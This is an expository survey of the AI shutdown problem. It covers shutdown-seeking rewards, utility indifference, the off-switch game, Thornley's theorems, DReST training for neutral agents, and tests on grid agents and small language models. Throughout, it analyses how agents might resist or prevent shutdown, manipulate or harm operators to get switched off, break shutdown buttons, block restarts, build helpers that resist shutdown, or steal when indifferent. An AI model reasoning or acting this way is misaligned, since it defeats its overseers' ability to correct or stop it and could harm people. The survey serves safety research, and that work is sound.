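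A graceful shutdown is harder to define once the agent has started something in the world. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent constructing a building with heavy machinery. Stopping the machines at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down could keep parts of the agent running for days. If each wind-down step earned -1, the agent would rather keep working than wind down for more than 68 steps. At 0 per step, it would have no reason to finish winding down. A reward of -0.1 per step avoids both problems, because even an endless wind-down would be worth -10, compared with -50 for work, and finishing would be better still.

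Research on low-impact agents, which try to keep their changes to the world small or reversible, could help with the definition. Conitzer hopes this research will let designers tell an agent to press the button and do nothing else. But on the building site, doing nothing else might be dangerous. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent with negative rewards and a shutdown reward of zero as "fairly safe" but not very useful. The paper can exclude harmful endings by counting only harmless shutdown states as safe, but someone still has to decide which states are harmless.

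### Giving people reasons to press the button

If the agent can't reach the off-switch, it can try to get people to use it. Soares and colleagues study this in a model where the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its ordinary payoff if they don't press the button, and a fixed payoff S if they do and the agent shuts down. Their Theorem 2 shows that if S is high enough, the agent will accept a loss in its ordinary work to make a press more likely.

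The threshold follows from comparing two expected payoffs. Let v be the payoff from ordinary work, m the amount that manipulation takes off it, p the chance of a press without manipulation and q the higher chance with it. The agent manipulates when

S > v + m(1-q)/(q-p).

If v is 10, m is 2, p is 10% and q is 50%, S has to exceed 12.5. If q is 95%, S has to exceed only about 10.1. The agent loses m only when nobody presses the button, so it expects to lose almost nothing if its method of getting people to press it is nearly certain to work. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to switch it off.

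The problem doesn't depend on negative rewards. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can prevent a button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed to what it expects otherwise. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences.

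Thorstad doesn't require agents to avoid causing their own shutdown, because encouraging it may be desirable when their actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe. An agent that truthfully reports a dangerous fault in itself makes shutdown more likely and helps its operators. But a shutdown-seeking agent gains just as much from inventing or creating a fault, if doing so is equally likely to get it shut down.

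In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, since its only result would be the agent's shutdown. Readers objected that the agent could do harm before it was shut down, and that greater harm would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. One reader compared the agent with a system that threatens people to get money for a factory. That system risks being switched off, which it wants to avoid, whereas the shutdown-seeking agent is rewarded for being switched off.

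The published paper drops the claim that shutdown would be the only result. Goldstein and Robinson now accept that the agent might behave in annoying or dangerous ways, and treat this as a problem of designing its environment. If an agent meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off, the developers can start again with a version that gets less reward for this than for doing the task. This is a good answer when the harm is small and reversible, but it doesn't help if the first attempt causes a disaster.

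Goldstein and Robinson also suggest a slow shutdown, which cuts the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but leaves it running. Whether this deters manipulation depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the agent receives -1 at every running step and its operators will switch it off when it finishes a task of 1,000 steps. If misbehaving for 5 steps triggers a slow shutdown, that shutdown has to last more than 995 steps for finishing the task to be the quicker way to shut down. Operators could afford this, since a system with so little computing power costs little to run. But Goldstein and Robinson define shutdown as computing power below a set level, so the slow phase would have to stay above that level while leaving the agent too weak to do harm.

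The draft also suggested giving the agent two kinds of shutdown, "happy" and "sad", and threatening a manipulative agent with the sad one. With γ at 0.99 and -1 per running step, finishing a 100-step task and then shutting down happily is worth -63.4. A sad shutdown deters a one-step manipulation if its value is below about -63, but if its value is below -100, the agent would rather run forever than shut down sadly. For a 1,000-step task, finishing is worth -99.996, which leaves almost no room between the two limits. Even for the shorter task, the threat gives an agent that can still finish a reason to protect itself from operators who might impose the sad shutdown.

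One reader proposed that people commit to switching the agent off as soon as it makes a plausible threat. The agent then has no need to carry the threat out. But making a threat becomes the quickest way to get switched off, so the agent has no reason to work.

### What counts as being off

Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting itself down by pressing the button. This is meant to rule out both an agent that disconnects the button and keeps pressing it, and one that gets itself shut down by destructive means.

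To express this in rewards, the designer must make every other ending worth no more than continuing to run. If other endings are worth -100 and work is worth -50, the agent avoids destroying itself, but it also gains 50 by preventing its operators from cutting the power. The designer should therefore count shutdown by an operator as a success too. This requires explicit end states with different values. A universal agent that treats missing probability as death can't distinguish between such endings, because they are all worth zero.

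The word "itself" is also ambiguous. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an agent with unusual views on personal identity might think it ceases to exist whenever it changes or splits into two new agents. In the worst case they mention, an agent that regards all its copies, or even all similar systems, as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that every part of itself was off.

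Whether a shutdown-seeking agent has a reason to stop its copies depends on whose rewards it counts. If 100 copies each expect a reward of -50 from work and the agent counts only its own, stopping is worth 50 to it and it doesn't care whether the others continue. If it adds up all their rewards, stopping every copy is worth 5,000. This gives it a reason to interfere with computers it doesn't run on, and could justify far more drastic steps.

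A reader of the draft asked what shutdown would mean for a system that runs many instances of a language model. It could mean that one instance stops, that all of them stop, or that someone deletes every stored copy, perhaps including modified versions. Goldstein replied that an agent with human-level general intelligence would have a concept of itself, and that a program that stores its memories as text could count as off when it stops adding to them. The reader objected that such a program could still act on the memories it already had.

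Agents may also build other agents. Soares and colleagues require that any successors an agent builds also obey shutdown commands. A shutdown-seeking agent that must make paperclips before its operators switch it off might build specialised helpers that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to be careful because, like human designers, it can't be sure that a helper will learn the right goal. It therefore has a reason to make the helper shutdown-seeking as well.

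This argument covers only the time before the agent's own shutdown. If a helper cuts a task from 100 steps to 50, the value of finishing rises from -63.4 to -39.5. The agent gains 23.9 and loses nothing if the helper becomes dangerous on step 51. Even before then, it has reason to worry only about a helper that might delay its shutdown, because being destroyed would bring about the end it seeks. One reader similarly argued that the agent could keep a helper under control until the operators let the agent shut down, leaving them with a helper that then pursues its own goal.

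An agent might help other systems shut down. Conitzer considers agents that follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. If such an agent expects similar systems to reason as it does, its decision to help them is evidence that they will help it. Under causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, this evidence is not a reason to help. Conitzer suggests that the designer could define the goal so that shutting down with other AI systems' help doesn't count.

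### Being switched back on

The value of zero that Martin and colleagues give to death assumes that the agent never comes back. If operators can restart the agent, shutdown is only a pause. Let s be the chance of a restart at each step while the agent is off, and V the value of running again. Each step spent off brings a reward of 0, so the value E of being off satisfies

E = γ(sV + (1-s)E), and therefore E = γsV/(1-γ(1-s)).

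Suppose γ is 0.99 and a restarted agent must work forever for a reward of -0.5 per step, so V is -50. The table shows the value of shutdown for several probabilities of a restart. The third column gives the largest number of steps, at -1 each, that the agent would spend on making a restart impossible before it shuts down. The last column gives the chance of success per attempt above which the agent abandons work to seek an ordinary shutdown.

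| Chance of restart per step | Value of shutdown | Steps worth spending to prevent restarts | Chance of success needed to abandon work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | -4.5 | 4 | 1.1% |
| 1% | -24.9 | 28 | 2.0% |
| 10% | -45.4 | 60 | 11% |

Shutdown is still better than work in every row, but a restart chance of 1% per step halves its advantage. Possible restarts weaken the tripwire, since the agent needs a better chance of success before it tries to bring about its shutdown. They also give the agent a reason to care what people do after it shuts down. One reader of the draft inferred that an agent seeking permanent shutdown might disempower humanity first so that no one could restart it.

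Goldstein and Robinson reply to the related worry that an agent might fear failing and never getting another chance. They argue that trying to disempower people is risky for the agent because people may stop it, so trying to shut down directly is more reliable. They add that people who notice can let it shut down.

How far this reply covers restarts depends on the chance of a restart and the risk of being stopped while preventing one. Suppose preventing restarts takes 10 steps, and the agent has to work forever if people stop the attempt. When the restart chance is 0.1%, the attempt is never worthwhile. At 1%, it is worthwhile if the risk of being stopped is below 34%, and at 10%, if the risk is below 79%. Letting the agent shut down helps only if it believes that nobody will restart it.

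Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent wanting only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off, especially if it has another goal to return to.

The choice of rewards can even reverse the agent's attitude to restarts. With γ still at 0.99, a reward of 100 for pressing the button is equivalent to -1 per running step only if shutdown is permanent. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of being restarted at each step and can press the button again at once. Pressing is then worth 197 instead of 100, because each restart brings another chance to collect the reward. This agent wants people to revive it, whereas the agent with negative rewards wants to prevent its revival. Goldstein and Robinson mention a similar risk, that training might accidentally produce an agent that tries to shut down as many times as possible.

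The designer can avoid giving the agent an incentive to prevent or encourage a restart by ending the sum of rewards at the first shutdown, as ordinary training already does at the end of each run. This works if the agent has learned exactly that objective. If it counts the restarted system's rewards as its own, the incentives return. Goldstein and Robinson plan to learn from each failure and build a new version, which the agent could then treat as its own revival.

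### Keeping the agents that stay

If developers discard every version of an agent that shuts itself down, they may gradually remove the goal that was supposed to make the agent safe. Suppose they train 1,000 versions, of which 950 seek shutdown and 50 don't because their training went wrong. In each round of tests, 80% of the remaining shutdown-seeking versions manage to shut down, and the developers discard them. The share of faulty versions rises from 5% to 21% after one round, 57% after two and 87% after three.

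This can happen even if no one tries to disable the safeguard, and changing the reward values doesn't prevent it. It would affect any design in which a working safeguard removes the agent and a broken one leaves it in use. A version of the agent may remain in use because it can't shut down or because it doesn't want to, and its ordinary work may look the same either way.

Developers can also keep the same agent and strengthen the barriers. If its chance of escape is 20% per attempt and they halve it five times, the chance falls to about 0.6%, which is too low for the agent in the table to abandon work, but the agent is still as capable as it was when it first set off the tripwire. Conitzer thinks even developers who deal with the cause of each shutdown before continuing will probably encounter a dangerous ability they hadn't anticipated.

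Goldstein and Robinson see an early shutdown as a sign that the designers need to improve the agent's environment. The designers' changes can improve the design or only make it harder for the agent to shut itself down.

Removing the shutdown goal deliberately may be harder than losing it through selection. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist such a change, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. Selection doesn't meet this resistance, because the versions that seek shutdown drop out by shutting themselves down.

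## Making an agent neutral about when it is shut down

A shutdown-seeking agent may do harm to reach its off-switch, and an ordinary agent may do harm to keep people from using it. An agent that valued stopping and continuing equally would have neither incentive. Choosing a constant termination value between the two extremes can't make an agent neutral in every state, because the value of continuing differs from state to state.

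### Why no constant works

Suppose continuing is worth 2 to the can robot when the office is nearly clean and 8 just after a party. If the designer sets the termination value at 5, the robot seeks shutdown in the nearly clean office, where it gains 3, and resists shutdown after the party, where it loses 3. Raising the termination value to 8 makes the robot neutral after the party, but it then gains 6 from shutdown in the nearly clean office.

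An agent is neutral about being shut down in a state only if the value of termination equals the value of continuing from that state. A single termination value can make it neutral everywhere only if continuing has the same value in every state, as it does when every step brings the same reward. Subtracting a constant c from every reward doesn't help. This lowers the value of continuing from V to V - cL, where L is the expected discounted number of remaining steps, so if termination is worth zero, the agent is neutral only where c equals V/L. If γ is 0.9 and the robot would otherwise run forever, L is 10, and the two states need different values of c, 0.2 and 0.8.

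The value of continuing also changes as events unfold. Soares and colleagues point out that an initially neutral agent could win a lottery and then have a reason to prevent its shutdown. After a large loss, the agent would have a reason to cause its shutdown.

A constant termination value can still keep the robot from interfering with the button if interfering would lose it enough reward. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. With a termination value of 5, the robot expects 6.5 after the party, and blocking the button would raise this to 8. In the clean office it expects 3.5, and pressing the button itself would raise this to 5. The gain is 1.5 in both cases, so the robot leaves the button alone if every way of interfering would lose it more than 1.5. More capable agents are likely to find ways to interfere that lose less reward, and the constant then has to be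 closer to the value of continuing.

### Compensating the agent for what it loses

Utility indifference replaces the constant termination reward with one that depends on what has happened so far. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, guarded by a person with a detonator. Such an AI ordinarily has a reason to take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposes letting a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, set off the explosives, and changing the AI's utility function so that the outcome of this event doesn't matter to it.

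The designer groups possible futures that share the same history up to the point where an explosion may occur. Within each group, the designer calculates the average utility of the futures with an explosion and of those without, then adds the difference to every future with an explosion. If explosion futures average 1 and the others average 8, each explosion future gains 7. In a group where the averages are 1 and 2, each gains only 1. The added utility therefore varies with the value of continuing, unlike a constant reward.

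Armstrong expects that an AI that turned against people would then leave the explosives alone, because seizing them would only complicate its plan. The event should have a fixed probability. If the AI became certain of an explosion, it would have no explosion-free futures left to average, and the correction would require dividing zero by zero.

Soares and colleagues add such a payment to their model of a shutdown button, in which the agent's first action can change the chance of a press. For each possible first action, the correction is

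(expected ordinary payoff if nobody presses) - (expected shutdown payoff if somebody presses).

If somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent receives a correction on top of the shutdown reward. Suppose an action is worth 8 if nobody presses the button, and shutting down properly is worth 1. The correction is 7, so the agent expects 8 either way. After a press, the correction is the same whatever the agent does next, so it can gain only by shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up any of the reward it expects without a press to change the chance of a press.

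Pronovost and colleagues' treatment of emergency stops applies the same idea in training, since it credits the agent with the estimated value of continuing.

The reward for shutdown also has to match the right alternative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent whatever reward it would expect once it has reached the button. Suppose this is 7. If a detour around the button would leave the agent with 6.9, it goes to the button and accepts shutdown. If it could instead get 7.1 by taking the button apart and using the pieces, it would take the button apart. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown, which here is 7.1.

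### Broken buttons and bad bets

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in their own version. One is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machines obey a shutdown command would lower its ordinary payoff from 10 to 9.9. Leaving the command out would lower the shutdown payoff from 0 to -1,000, because the machines would keep running after a press. But the correction would then rise from 9.9 to 1,010, bringing the total payoff after a press to 10. The agent therefore leaves the command out to gain 0.1.

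The other fault is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. *Human Control* (2023) describes the method the same way, and Everitt and colleagues report Armstrong's later result that indifference is, in a certain sense, equivalent to ignorance of the event. Such an agent takes bets with large expected losses. Suppose a bet adds 1 to the agent's payoff if nobody presses the button and subtracts 100 if somebody does. If the chance of a press is 99%, the expected loss is 98.99. The agent still accepts, because the bet raises its payoff without a press by 1, and the correction raises its payoff after a press to match.

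The agent can even gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after a bad outcome. In Soares and colleagues' example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

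An agent that can't reach the button might commit to doing damage after every disappointing result, so that people press the button. Soares and colleagues think this problem might be solved by calculating expectations from what the agent's action would cause, instead of from what an unpressed button is evidence of. They consider the broken-button fault harder to fix, because compensating the agent for its losses is central to the method.

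### A robot that is unsure of its own worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown instead of using compensating rewards to make it neutral. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Being off is worth zero to the person. The robot aims to do what is best by the person's preferences but doesn't know whether its action is worth more or less than zero to them.

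Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth -8. Acting at once has an expected value of 2.8, and switching off has a value of 0. If the person knows the action's worth and stops the robot whenever it is negative, waiting has an expected value of 6. The robot therefore waits and leaves the person able to switch it off.

Whether the robot waits for the person's decision depends on how reliable the person is and how unsure the robot is. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 - 9.2e, so the robot waits only if e is below 35%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good waits only if e is below about 4%. Everitt and colleagues also note that the agent may ignore a shutdown command when the person is likely to choose badly.

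The robot's estimates must also have the correct zero point. Suppose a design error adds 9 to its estimates of the action's worth, raising them from 10 and −8 to 19 and 1, while the person still judges by the true values. The robot now expects 11.8 from acting at once and 11.4 from waiting, so it acts without asking.

An agent that learns from people may also try to influence what they teach it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into making amendments that remove barriers to a higher score. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They argue that the agent must have the user's good as its goal, and that giving it this goal seems to require solving the alignment problem first.

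### Thornley's theorems

The difficulty with constants doesn't depend on the agent adding up rewards. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that have preferences but might not maximise any numerical utility.

The First Theorem, the one Thorstad restates, covers preventing a press as well as causing one. Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it prefers a 90% chance of that outcome to a 50% chance, so it tries to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it tries to cause one.

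The theorem's conditions look innocuous. The agent's preferences must be transitive, not depend on which other options are available, and favour higher chances of better outcomes. The agent must also be indifferent to moving probability between equally good prospects, think at least one step ahead, and not care about having interfered with the button, apart from the consequences.

The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will usually prefer that its shutdown button be pressed or prefer that it not be. The theorem assumes that preferences are complete, which means that if the agent prefers neither of two options, they tie exactly, and any improvement to either breaks the tie. Suppose an agent's task is to discover facts. It can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If a short run with 3 facts ties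 with a long run with 2, then a short run with 4 is better than that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason to influence the button.

The Third Theorem covers agents that must give up something to interfere with their shutdown. To be of much use, a fact-finding agent must prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 now. If it must spend all its present effort to avoid being shut down before then, it will prefer finding nothing now and 101 facts later to finding 50 now and shutting down. With discounted rewards and termination worth zero, an agent will give up as many as 90 facts now when γ is 0.9, but no more than 40 when γ is 0.4. The theorem also covers agents that prefer shutdown, which will make similar sacrifices to cause it.

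Patience therefore makes an agent more useful but also more willing to make sacrifices to control the shutdown button. Thornley sees some promise in impatient agents, if people can ensure that interfering with the button requires a greater sacrifice than the agent will make.

A designer could also train an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, which violates the last condition of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts that anyone could verify the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

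Thorstad argues that the First Theorem shows less than it seems to, because it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request may change what the agent does, just as a dog that would prefer to eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. The request is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will have a reason not to defy them. On this view, the theorem makes catastrophic resistance likely only if agents badly misunderstand what people want or care little about it. Thornley wants a safeguard that works even for such agents.

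### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Utility indifference avoids the theorems by making preferences depend on the available options. Thornley and colleagues instead drop completeness. They want an agent to have preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Under their behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

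Suppose the can robot chooses between a short run that collects 2 cans, a short run that collects 3, and a long run that collects 1. It always picks the 3-can short run over the 2-can one, but picks at random between the long run and either short run. No utility function can represent this pattern, because the long run would need the same utility as both short runs, which have different utilities.

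A constant shift in rewards and a constant termination value don't affect such an agent's preferences, because each changes the total reward of every run of a given length by the same amount. A large enough downward shift moved the three-step run A ahead of the endless run B, but this agent never compares the two because their lengths differ.

A neutral agent doesn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In practice, an agent chooses between actions that each leave some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one. Suppose the robot collects 4 cans if its run is short and 10 if it is long. Allowing shutdown gives a 90% chance of a short run. Resisting cuts this to 10%, but the effort means the robot collects one can fewer in either case. The expected number of cans is 4.6 if it allows shutdown and 8.4 if it resists, so an ordinary agent resists. The neutral agent compares the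 two actions separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it 4 cans instead of 3 in a short run and 10 instead of 9 in a long one, so it allows shutdown.

Thornley and colleagues derive this behaviour from two further assumptions. The first is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give up resources to make one of them more likely. The second is that resisting shutdown always uses resources that the agent could have used for its goals. They compare an agent that violates the first assumption to a person who decides to settle a question with a coin toss and then pays to bias the coin.

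A neutral agent can still make long-term investments. It can weigh what it gains in long runs against what it loses in short ones, using weights that don't depend on its actions. If long and short runs have equal weight, an action that yields 3 cans in a long run and none in a short one is worth 1.5 cans, which is better than an action that yields 1 can in either case. The agent acts as if it can't affect when shutdown comes, though it may expect shutdown at any time.

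### Rewarding variety

Thornley and colleagues train agents to have these preferences with a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same task many times in a series, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. On attempt i, collecting an item worth x brings a reward of

λᴺ⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ᐟᵏ × x/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length in the series, and k is the number of lengths available. The divisor m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so the best run of each length scores 1 before the discount.

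Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible run lengths, and the agent always collects everything it can. The reward for the first run is 1 for either length. If the agent chose the short run, the reward for a second short run is 0.9⁰·⁵, or about 0.949, while the reward for a long run is 0.9⁻⁰·⁵, or about 1.054. After two short runs, the reward is 0.9 for a third short run and about 1.111 for a long one.

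Alternating would score best, but the agent can't tell which attempt it is on or remember what it chose before, so it can only choose each length with some fixed probability. Over two attempts, always choosing the same length earns 1.949 in total, and choosing each length with equal probability earns 2.001. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of two or more attempts, the best policy chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

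This training depends on the sign of the rewards, even though the preferences it aims for do not. If the best run of either length scored -1 before the discount, then after one short run, a second short run would score -0.949 and a long run would score -1.054. Repeating the same length would score higher, so the best policy would always choose the same length. The experiments avoid this problem because their rewards are never negative.

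### Tests in small grids

Thornley and colleagues tested the method on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins. In their main example, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent presses a button that delays the end by another 4 steps. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

They measured the agent's usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split, 0.5 for a split of about 89 to 11, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.

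They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 attempts in series of 64. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the delay button, averaging 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, so training for neutrality took little extra time.

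An agent that always avoids the delay button may not be safer. It prefers short runs, and a more capable agent with that preference might misbehave to get shut down.

In practice, designers often won't know the most an agent could achieve in a given time, so they can't calculate m exactly. Thornley and colleagues therefore tested training without dividing by m. One length offered a coin worth 1, and the other offered a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough, and a lower λ would allow larger errors.

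### Neural networks and language models

In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues extended the tests by training neural networks on many grids, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and then testing them on grids they had not seen. The DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, and for neutrality they scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. Agents trained with an ordinary reward were more useful on the training grids, but on the new grids the DReST agents were more useful by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

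They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written prompts. Each prompt offered a choice between a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, both models chose the good short run and the good long run almost equally often, and almost never chose a bad run.

Another 500 prompts tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence shutdown, which training had not covered. One option did not change the chances of shutdown. The other made a long run more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score for each length, as resisting did for the can robot. The table gives the average probabilities that the models assigned to each option.

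| Model | Choosing a long run, before training | After | Paying to influence shutdown, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.9% | 50.2% | 41.8% | 22.7% |

Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama. After training, both figures were below 1%. Random guessing would have moved Llama's 41.8% up towards 50%, so training did more than teach it to choose at random. But a model that acted on these probabilities would still give something up to influence shutdown in roughly a quarter of cases, which a fully neutral agent would never do.

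In control prompts where influencing shutdown improved the score for each run length, a neutral agent should influence it. Qwen favoured doing so, but Llama had become reluctant even then. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could get a longer run by influencing a human overseer, and training cut how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 100, and one that chooses at random averages 50.5. Both have a usefulness of 1, because usefulness is measured only against the coins available in the chosen length. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off with the money he kept whether or not he is jailed, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

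Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They haven't yet tested whether neutral agents are useful in that sense too, but they expect so, since such agents can work well towards long-term goals without trying to lengthen their runs.

The tax dodger's reasoning can also make an agent reckless. Suppose an agent earns 2 at the first step by stealing or 1 by working honestly. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown after that step from 1% to 99%, and an agent that keeps running earns another 100. The expected total is 100 for honest work and 3 for stealing. But stealing earns more whether the agent is shut down after the first step (2 instead of 1) or keeps running (102 instead of 101), so a neutral agent steals. It then lets people shut it down, and they can retrain it to value honesty, but the theft has already happened by then.

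Neutral agents can also arrange to be shut down early when a long run would give a low reward. Suppose a long run gives a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while a short run always gives 0. If shutdown doesn't depend on the coin, the average reward for long runs is 5. An agent that arranges to be shut down early after tails raises that average to 10 without lowering the average for short runs. It has to commit to this before the toss, because afterwards it has nothing to gain from influencing shutdown. Designers can discourage this by making such commitments lower the agent's reward.

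Neutrality also doesn't stop an agent from building helpers that resist shutdown, if the helpers improve its results however long it runs before being shut down. Exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, but other helpers might not be. A neutral agent wouldn't use extra resources to hide its helpers from people who might shut it down.

All of this assumes that training makes the agent neutral. Thornley and colleagues accept that this could be as hard as giving an agent the right goals, but they expect it to be easier because neutrality is simple and the length of a run is easy to observe, so designers are less likely to reward the wrong behaviour.
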